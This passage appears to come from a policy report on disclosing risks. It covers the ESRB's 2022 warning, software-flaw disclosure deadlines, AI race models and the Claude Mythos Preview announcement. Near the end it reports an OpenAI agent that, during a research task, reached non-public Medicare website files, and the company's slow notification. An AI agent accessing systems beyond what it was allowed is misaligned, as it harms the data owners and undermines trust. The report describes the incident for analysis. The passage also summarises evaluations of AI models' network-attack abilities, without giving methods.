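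Daily prices are poor evidence of the warning's effect because so much else happened in the last week of September. Besides the gilt crisis, there was an Italian election and the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines. If bank shares rose by 1% on the day of publication, for example, the warning may have had no effect, or it may have taken two percentage points off a 3% rise that relief over the Bank of England's intervention would otherwise have produced.

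Monetary tightening makes longer comparisons just as difficult. The ECB raised its interest rates by 0.75 percentage points on 8 September and by the same amount on 27 October. Higher rates reduce the value of existing bonds and raise banks' borrowing costs, whatever the ESRB publishes. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2022* (2022) described falling asset prices, volatile markets and unexpectedly large margin calls over the year. A researcher could therefore infer almost nothing about the warning's effect from a rise in bank funding costs between August and November.

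Comparing EU banks with each other doesn't help either, since the warning covered them all. American banks could be the comparison group, but expensive gas and the trouble in London probably hurt European banks more. The best test would compare the prices of bank shares and of credit insurance on banks in the minutes just before and after the ESRB posted its press release. If neither moved, the warning probably contained nothing that surprised investors, though this test would miss savers who reacted more slowly.

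One large bank run did begin within days of the warning's publication. In early October, rumours about the Swiss bank Credit Suisse spread on social media, and its clients withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs over the last quarter of 2022. Nothing suggests that the warning caused the run. The bank was outside the EU, and years of scandals and losses had given clients plenty of reasons to leave. But the case shows why calm averages for EU banks can't establish that nobody was close to panic that autumn.

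Still, the warning plausibly did little harm. It repeated public information, named no bank, and reached savers whose deposits were mostly insured by national schemes. In terms of the earlier bank example, it may have lowered creditors' estimate of their bank's survival by a point or two, far too little to make them withdraw their money.

An authority can't learn much about the next episode from a single calm one, though. Under the break-even rule, the decision to publish can depend on whether publication adds one percentage point or three to the risk of a panic. Someone who thought these two figures equally likely before September 2022, and then saw no panic, should now give the lower one a 50.5% chance of being right.

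### Which risks came about

More than a year after the warning was published, Lagarde (2023), the ESRB's chair, reviewed the risks in *The European Systemic Risk Board's first general warning one year on*. The worst case, in which they all materialised together, had not happened. Some had partly materialised, and she thought others still might. The table combines her assessment with the ESRB's annual report.

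| Risk in the warning | Grade in September 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Households and companies unable to pay their debts | Severe | Inflation squeezed real incomes, but employment held up |
| Sharp fall in asset prices | Severe | Gilt crisis in 2022; American bank failures and swings in US Treasury bonds in 2023 |
| Losses and low profits at banks | Severe | EU banks' profitability reached its highest level in a decade, and bad loans stayed low |
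| Housing | Elevated | Markets slowed in an orderly way |
| Commercial property | Elevated | Sales fell by about half in a year, and an index of property companies by 39% |
| Cyber incidents | Elevated | Many incidents, but no collapse of the system |
| Government debt | Elevated | The outlook worsened, but no EU government defaulted |

Lagarde's examples of falling asset prices all come from Britain and the United States, though the warning was about the EU's financial system. They support the Board's view that rising interest rates could expose hidden weaknesses, but not its view of where this would happen. The gilt crisis is good evidence of the Board's foresight, since the Board adopted the warning a day before the British budget. But the Board published the warning only after the Bank of England had intervened, which was too late for it to serve as a public alert.

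The American bank failures of March 2023 exposed a gap in the warning. The ESRB's explanation of how EU banks might get into trouble had concentrated on borrowers who couldn't repay. Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble because its bonds lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors withdrew their money when they noticed. The ESRB didn't miss the danger completely, since it had covered losses on assets elsewhere in the warning and had told banks to watch their liquidity. By the end of that month it had added "interest rate and funding risks" to its description of the threats to EU banks, and had raised its rating of the risk from cyber incidents from elevated to severe.

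The energy crisis that the Board feared most didn't arrive. The ESRB credited energy savings by households and firms and a mild winter. Financial supervisors had little to do with either, although bank supervisors were among the warning's main addressees. Cheaper energy and better bank profits also improved the outlook.

The warning could still have been right, because the Board had said that bad outcomes had become more likely, which can be true even if they don't occur. But acting on it could have left people worse off. An investor who sold her European shares in response would have missed at least part of the recovery that began in October.

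### What the warning changed

Lagarde (2022) first defended the warning in December 2022, in *Macroprudential policy in Europe*, calling it a reflection of exceptional times and stressing that banks and other financial firms needed to be resilient. Private contact continued after the public warning. Ten days before defending it, Lagarde had held a confidential meeting about the risks with the chair and vice-chairs of the European Parliament's economic committee.

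By November 2023 Lagarde was making stronger claims about the warning. She admitted that its exact effect was hard to pinpoint, because supervisors deal with thousands of decisions by banks and other firms every day, but she concluded that it had "proved impactful". She argued that it had helped policymakers push through reforms and had clearly worked against their "inaction bias", the tendency to put off unpopular measures.

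She didn't name a government, supervisor or bank that had changed a decision because of the warning. She also credited it with slowing decisions where haste would have been harmful, and with helping policymakers resist calls to weaken the rules. All this is possible, but if a faster reform, a slower decision and an unchanged law all count as successes, it is hard to think of an outcome that would have counted as a failure.

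According to the ESRB's annual report, 13 countries, including France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, raised their countercyclical capital buffers between April 2022 and March 2023. Finland, Liechtenstein, Malta and Slovenia introduced another type of capital buffer. Seven countries adopted or changed limits on borrowers, mostly to tighten them.

Almost half of that period came before the warning. The Board had noted in September that some national authorities had already tightened their policies and that others were considering it. According to the annual report, much of the ESRB's own work on the problems named in the warning had also begun earlier. A fair test would count only the decisions that authorities took after 22 September and identify which of those were already in preparation before that date. A count of buffers can't show when preparation began, though minutes or interviews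 might.

Bank capital gives even less support to the idea that the warning made the system safer that winter. At the end of 2022, EU banks' core capital averaged 15.5% of risk-weighted assets. That was high by historical standards but about 0.3 percentage points lower than a year earlier. Banks got through the winter mainly on strength they had built up in earlier years, under rules that legislators had tightened after 2008.

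The clearest follow-up was a recommendation on commercial property, which the ESRB issued in December 2022 and which the addressees have to answer. It covered banks, investment funds and insurers, and the ESRB used it to ask the European Commission to fill gaps in data and regulation. The Board had evidently decided that a general appeal for resilience wasn't enough for this risk.

Naked Capitalism's complaint that the warning was late and contained nothing new is partly right. Anyone who had followed the ESRB since March already knew most of it, and higher buffers would take too long to help that winter. But a warning with little new information is also among the safest to publish, and supervisors may still find it useful when justifying an unpopular demand to a bank. It would have been riskier for the ESRB to reveal a previously unknown threat in March, before markets had adjusted to the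 war.

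## Software flaws: private notice first, publication later

A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software can tell its maker privately or tell everyone, including criminals. Most researchers now tell the maker first and the public later, a form of staged disclosure they call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw and sets a date for publication, often 90 days later. The maker writes a fix, known as a patch, and releases it to users. The finder publishes the technical details once users have had time to install the patch, or on the set date if there is still no patch.

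A software maker knows from the day it is told of a flaw when the flaw will be made public, whereas a minister who receives an ESRB warning can hope that the Board won't vote to publish it.

### Who enforces the deadline

No law sets the 90-day deadline, but the finder enforces it by publishing the flaw. If the maker has done nothing by then, its customers learn of a flaw they can't yet fix. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed the deadline. After these disclosures caused controversy, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for makers that had already scheduled a patch.

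Until November 2026, Project Zero followed what it called its *90+30 policy*. If a maker released a patch on day 47, Project Zero published the details 30 days later, on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, it normally published them then. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker got only seven days instead of 90.

Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the maker, whether or not the maker has fixed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If a maker takes 85 days to release a patch, its users therefore have five days to install it before publication, instead of the 30 they had under the old rule. Project Zero had adopted a similar rule in 2020, and Security Magazine reported that it hoped makers would release patches faster and more users would install them.

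Since July 2025 Project Zero has also published a short notice about a week after each report. The notice gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't explain how the flaw could cause harm (Willis, 2025). iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* reports Willis's view that this won't help attackers. He is probably right about most of them, but the notice does show them where to look, which is more useful to someone with an AI model that can search a program with little effort.

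Public authorities also set deadlines for makers. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report certain flaws since 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must alert a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send them a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users, and if it doesn't, the national team may do so. These duties don't cover flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, so for those the pressure still comes mainly from the finder.

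### Do makers fix flaws faster?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether disclosing a flaw publicly makes software makers patch it faster. They used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. For example, if makers had a 1% chance of finishing a patch on any given day, half would finish within 69 days. With a 2.5% chance, half would finish within 28 days.

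The researchers couldn't choose at random which flaws became public, and a flaw that gets out early may be one that the maker would have hurried to fix anyway. They also measured how makers responded to actual disclosures, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that makers also hurry to avoid future disclosures.

Project Zero's own records offer some evidence about the threat. By 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed 46 reports from that year whose 90 days had run out. Counting the listed fix times gives these results:

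| Days since the report | Flaws fixed by then, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 15 |
| 60 | 21 |
| 90 | 37 |

Makers fixed 15 of the flaws between day 70 and day 90 but only two in the 27 days before that, as one would expect if they were working to the deadline. But several fixes came in batches from the same company, so the 15 fixes were not 15 independent decisions.

Makers fixed three of the remaining nine flaws four to 11 days late and had not yet fixed the other six. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so even Project Zero's employer can miss the deadline. In 2020 Project Zero had reported that makers fixed 97.7% of its findings in time. Neither figure shows what makers would have done without a deadline.

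### What attackers do after publication

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) examined whether attackers had exploited software flaws before the flaws became public, using records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. The records listed program files that the computers had downloaded since 2008, including malicious ones that nobody had recognised at the time. Once a flaw was public and Symantec had identified files that exploited it, the researchers could check when those files had first appeared.

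"Before We Knew It", a study of 11 million computers, identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For 11 of them, nobody seems to have known about these early attacks. Attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw.

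The highest figures may partly reflect better detection, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards, and antivirus companies usually learn to recognise an attack only once the flaw is public. The published description is also not the only cause of the increase, since patches tend to appear on the day of disclosure or soon after, and attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs. Attackers also already had working tools for all 18 flaws, and might need longer to exploit one that only the finder had known about. However, of the other flaws they eventually exploited, they had started on 42% within 30 days of disclosure.

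Even with these reservations, the study gives good reason to think that publication attracts attackers. It is also evidence against keeping flaws secret, since the victims of the secret attacks went undefended for most of a year.

### Why both findings can be true

The prospect of publication can push a software maker to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. A deadline that the maker meets therefore brings most of the benefit of publication with little of the harm. When a maker misses the deadline, publication exposes its users to attack. But if the finder stays silent to protect them, other makers learn that the deadline is negotiable.

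The damage from publication depends on how many people have installed the patch. Suppose attackers use a secret flaw to break into 10 computers a day, and try 1,000 a day once it is public. Without a patch, publication multiplies the break-ins by 100. If 99% of computers have the patch, 10 attacks a day succeed, the same as before, and at 99.9% only one does. If the finder had stayed silent, the original 10 a day might have continued for another year. So the finder should publish details after most users have installed the patch, not on the day the maker releases it. The extra 30 days in Project Zero's old rule were meant to give users time to install it.

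Private notice followed by publication works only if the maker can write a patch and users can install it. If there is no patch, a deadline only sets the date when attackers learn of the flaw, though users may still be able to protect themselves by switching the product off. Even a finished patch may take months to reach people whose devices come from a different company than the one that wrote it. Of the 57 fixes on Project Zero's list, only 11 have a known date when the first user's device was protected.

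Secrecy during the 90 days also helps only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves. If they have a 0.1% chance of finding it each day, their chance over 90 days is about 9%. At 1% a day, it is about 60%, and a 30-day deadline would reduce it to 26%. But publishing an unpatched flaw raises the chance that attackers know about it to 100%. A shorter deadline is worthwhile only if it gets enough makers to finish patches sooner, or if users have some other way to protect themselves.

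### More flaws and less time

AI models that find flaws quickly weaken both of these conditions. In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB notes that software makers usually get 90 days before a flaw is published, an arrangement that developed when such discoveries were rare. The ESRB expects frontier models to find many more flaws. It also says these models can turn a flaw into a working attack tool in minutes or hours, where human experts needed days or weeks, and calls the result "a collapse of defensive time buffers".

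Banks test patches before installing them. If too many urgent patches arrive together, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws unpatched and installing patches it has barely tested, which could cause outages. The ESRB also thinks attackers will probably eventually obtain models as capable as those that defenders now use under controlled conditions.

The number of flaws found has already grown a great deal. The AI developer Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, its strongest family of models for finding flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, though this is Anthropic's own count, from a survey of a limited number of partners. The security firm VulnCheck, cited in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*,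 put the number of flaws discovered in 2026 at 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Flaws are also being found faster than they are fixed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, more than 99% of the flaws it had found still had no patch, according to *Policy Pulse*.

In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic responded by shortening their deadlines.

| | Earlier deadline | New deadline |
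|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, all flaws | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 |

Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, also covers software makers that don't answer. After 15 days without a reply, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the deadline passes. A maker can ask for 14 more days if it is making progress. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a large number of findings to one project.

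Both companies argue that a secret flaw no longer stays secret for long. Anthropic says that other parties are finding the same flaws more often, which it would expect if one model can find what another has found. This is plausible, but it is the company's own observation, and the case for a 30-day deadline depends heavily on how often flaws are found again. If the chance of that is 0.1% a day, shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk that someone else finds the flaw in that time by only six percentage points.

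The companies disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero sees no reason to vary it, since a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix severe flaws, presumably because attackers who find one can do more harm. But publishing a severe flaw without a patch also does more harm, so severity alone doesn't justify a shorter deadline.

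Critics doubt that makers can keep up. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that the people who maintain software would "burn out and give up". Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't hire more staff when reports increase. At the pace Project Zero recorded, makers would have missed a 30-day deadline for 31 of the 46 flaws. They may well speed up, since many seem to work to whatever deadline they have. But when Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines, it also gave makers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day deadline, which suggests that even that deadline was hard to meet.

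The surge in reports may be temporary. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), a reader, Clive Robinson, argued that AI models are mostly finding old mistakes of familiar kinds that nobody had been paid to look for. He expects far fewer reports once software makers have cleared this backlog. If he is right, a 30-day deadline would be easier to meet in a few years than in 2027. But new code brings new mistakes, and programmers now write it faster with AI. The post itself presents an article by Melissa Hathaway, who calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. An American executive order of June 2026 took a small step toward this by planning a federal clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. According to *Policy Pulse*, the clearinghouse might either support the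 existing practice or compete with it.

### What carries over to an AI model

Staged disclosure works best for an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers. If a researcher reports a way round the model's safeguards, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user at once. Ordinary software patches rarely spread that fast. But the same method may work on several developers' models, and each developer may have thousands of business customers with products built on its model. *Policy Pulse* asked in May 2026 what a disclosure period should look like when the flaw affects "every API consumer" (every customer whose software connects to the model).

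Flaws are much harder to deal with in a model that anyone can download, because people keep copies and the developer can't make them install a safer version. A deadline would pressure a company that can no longer do much about the flaw, and after publication everyone with a copy would know what to try.

Sometimes the danger is a model's ability rather than a mistake in it, as when a model is very good at finding software flaws. Other people's software then needs the repairs, so a private warning would have to reach thousands of makers and would probably leak. The developer is also often the first to know, so there may be no outside finder to set a deadline. The equivalent of independent discovery is a rival building a comparable model, which the announcement may encourage by showing that it is possible. If the ESRB is right that attackers will get such models anyway, secrecy only delays them,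 and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to make repairs.

An authority could still adopt Project Zero's practice of publishing a bare notice first and the details later. It could announce that a model has a dangerous ability and name the kinds of system at risk, but withhold how to get the model to use it. Choosing when to publish the details would be harder. A fixed date might come before every maker had finished its repairs, but if the authority promised to wait for them all, the slowest could delay publication indefinitely. Software researchers set deadlines to prevent such delays.

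## Two AI disclosures of 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the Medicare portal breach

An authority that announces a dangerous ability in an AI model can help people misuse it, even without explaining how. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) classifies the harms of true information partly by what the reader learns. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because showing that something is possible can make other people more likely to try it and succeed. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and an alert can point to an effective one.

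Withholding the details removes only the data hazard. Suppose a regulator announces that a new model is very good at finding flaws in banking software. A criminal can't use that announcement to break into a bank, but it may lead him to switch from writing fraudulent emails to testing AI models on bank software. Silence is also risky because an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

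Bostrom also separates enemy hazards, where information strengthens someone who wants to hurt us, from competitiveness hazards, where it strengthens a rival who may intend no harm. A developer that reads about a competitor's model is usually a rival of this kind, but it can still endanger other people if it responds by cutting corners on safety. Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, so it can't settle whether a particular alert is worth publishing.

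### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed, randomly assigned skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e equals 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

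If the teams know each other's skill, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows the leader to be completely safe.

If each team knows only its own skill, strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams gamble. A gambler wins only when all the other teams are weak too. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

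| Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Telling everyone how skilled the teams are raises the risk in every row except the last, where the rivals are less hostile and skill matters less compared with risk-taking. The risk is lowest when teams don't even know their own skill. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, but a developer that has tested a powerful model is no longer in it.

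These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states compete, and the one ahead by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. If m is 1, it wins only 52% of the time, so it gains little by sacrificing safety for a slightly better score.

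Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. In the example they plot, with enmity of 0.9, this happens once m, which measures that decisiveness, reaches 6. Below that, publication makes the race safer on average. States that discover they are close may still cut corners, but the added danger is smaller than the safety gained when states discover they are far apart and compete less. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, also finds that a much weaker state holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up.

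The Cold War offers examples of both effects, though the researchers chose them as illustrations, not as a test. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. Soviet leaders also boasted, without proof, that they were mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In the model, proof of a large Soviet lead would have discouraged the Americans from racing. It is hard to believe that Washington would have given up, but the episode suggests that an unverified boast can provoke a rival.

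Both models leave out two effects of a warning. They treat skill as fixed, so a rival can't learn from an announcement that something is possible and then build it. They also leave out people outside the race using the information to protect themselves, which is the main reason to publish a warning. Both models also assume a single prize. A race to release a slightly better AI model every few months is probably less decisive, though developers who think the first very powerful AI will settle everything may act as if they were competing for a single prize.

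### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and said the company would not make it generally available. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. It published technical details only for flaws that had already been patched. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic released the idea but withheld the most dangerous data.

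Anthropic gave early access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so this was a staged disclosure. Google, which develops competing AI models, could learn much more about Mythos by using it than other rivals could by reading about it. By June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October it expanded a programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply for three levels of access.

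Anthropic also had a commercial interest in Mythos. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Its announcement that the model could outperform all but the most skilled humans at finding flaws was therefore an advertisement as well as a warning. The Decoder asked that spring whether Mythos was really too dangerous to release. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, recounts that governments disagreed about the model but thought they needed independent verification.

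Britain provided it within a week. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos and had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

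The Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems if given access to the network. It couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and it didn't check Anthropic's count of flaws in real software. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the evaluation backed up Anthropic's claims. It did support the general claim that the model was unusually capable, but it didn't show how much danger a bank with good security faced.

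Publishing the evaluation probably helped attackers very little. It contained scores but no methods, and the accompanying advice, such as installing security updates and controlling access, was useful mostly to defenders. The evaluation may also have reduced the kind of danger that the Soviet missile boasts created. Rivals and regulators who would otherwise have had to guess whether Anthropic was exaggerating now had figures from a body that doesn't sell AI models.

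Independence doesn't remove the commercial benefit, though. Willison cites Drew Breunig's argument that defenders have to spend more on tokens than attackers do if the model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays to run it. If Breunig is right, even an official warning about Mythos gives its readers a reason to buy more of what Anthropic and its competitors sell.

### What banks heard in private and in public

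US officials knew about the model before the public did, since Anthropic had been discussing it with them. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met privately with the heads of large banks that regulators class as systemically important. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported the meeting, citing anonymous sources. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

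The meeting stayed secret for about two days before news of it leaked. The leak probably did little harm, because Anthropic had already disclosed the danger publicly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting clearly reflected Anthropic's earlier talks with the government.

Other authorities also combined closed meetings with public statements.

| Date in 2026 | In private | In public |
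|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve brief bank chiefs | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada meets major lenders | Hassett discusses the US meeting |
| 14 April | | Bank of England governor says regulators must quickly understand the model |
| 22 April | Bank of England's resilience group meets | The group says the industry is "prepared" |
| 15 May | | British authorities tell firms how to respond |
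| 23 July | | Bank of England governor publishes a letter on AI and cyber attacks |

Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, spoke of major cybersecurity dangers. The Bank had already planned closed discussions with financial firms, the Treasury and the security agencies, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). After meeting on 22 April, the group said UK banks were "prepared" for the risk from Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

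Three weeks later, the authorities were less reassuring. In a joint statement on the website of the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, they told firms that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and that firms that had underinvested in basic security would probably become more exposed. This can be consistent with April's reassurance, because an industry can be prepared overall while some of its firms aren't. But the authorities named neither the unprepared firms nor the model, so a customer couldn't tell whether her own bank was unprepared.

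This reticence protects banks from stigma and also keeps information about their weak points from attackers. The chair of the EU's securities regulator warned in an interview that cyber attacks could become faster but declined to discuss individual AI companies, as Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026) reports. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) denied that the Bank's own defences were unsophisticated but would not describe them in detail. He did say publicly that frontier AI might lead to faster attacks, worse outages and more convincing scams.

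Anthropic shared the most sensitive material privately. At Bailey's request, it agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). Supervisors could use that information to ask particular firms for repairs. If it had been published, criminals could have used it to choose their targets. The public statements were meant to reach the many smaller firms that are not invited to the Treasury.

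### Did the announcement change what attackers or rivals did?

To blame the announcement for an attack or a rival's project, someone would have to find a decision that would have been different without it. Neither the AI Security Institute's evaluation nor the British joint statement identifies one. This is weak evidence that there was none, since neither was meant to look for one, and criminals don't usually explain where they got their ideas. Better evidence might come from court cases, or from a rival's internal plans dated before and after 7 April.

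Progress already under way explains much of what happened next. The AI Security Institute notes that two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In May it tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the simulated company attack in six of ten attempts and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5's abilities almost certainly came from earlier work, because OpenAI could hardly have read about Mythos in April, planned a response and trained a new model within about a month.

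This doesn't rule out an effect on later models. A developer might have moved researchers to cyber work after reading the announcement, and the results would appear only after several months. They would look much like the progress the Institute already expected, since it had written that other developers would probably build models with similar abilities.

The harm from such an effect depends on how soon attackers would have obtained a comparable model without the announcement. If the announcement shortened that time from 12 months to 11, defenders would lose a twelfth of their time for repairs, which they could easily make up if more of them started work in April. If attackers would otherwise have had the model in three months, losing a month would be much worse. But silence would also achieve less in that case, because most organisations would have learned of the danger from the attacks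 three months later.

Anthropic's partners found those 10,000 flaws because they had the model, and they could have found them without a public announcement. The announcement did help people outside the project, because a bank could tell its board why it needed more people to install patches, a software maintainer could apply for access, and Bailey could tell other regulators to pay attention without breaking a confidence. No one seems to have measured how many organisations did any of this because of the announcement, so its benefits are as uncertain as its harms.

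### How the Medicare breach became known

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, and had asked it to research medical spending. On 18 June San Francisco time (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The files contained general statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

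Most of what is known about the delay comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the website, released them to parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from them.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent reaches the non-public files | 0 |
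| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the website offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

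OpenAI said it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had sent the email to the agency's address for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged problems with the company's protocols. OpenAI then apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

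Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but that he now thought it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the company had promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future and keep them updated.

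The government was also slow to act. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, began checking the flaw only after the weekend, and rated the incident's impact as low. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Gallagher later said that the government hadn't been confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI had also excused its delay by saying it wanted to understand the facts first, but it took at least 29 days to tell the government, which told the public 14 days after the email.

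Officials also worried that OpenAI might publish first. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff noticed news reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The agency's head of information security replied that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Six days later Albanese announced the breach. The prospect of publication gave the government a reason not to wait much longer, though the documents don't show that it hurried him.

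### The rapid review

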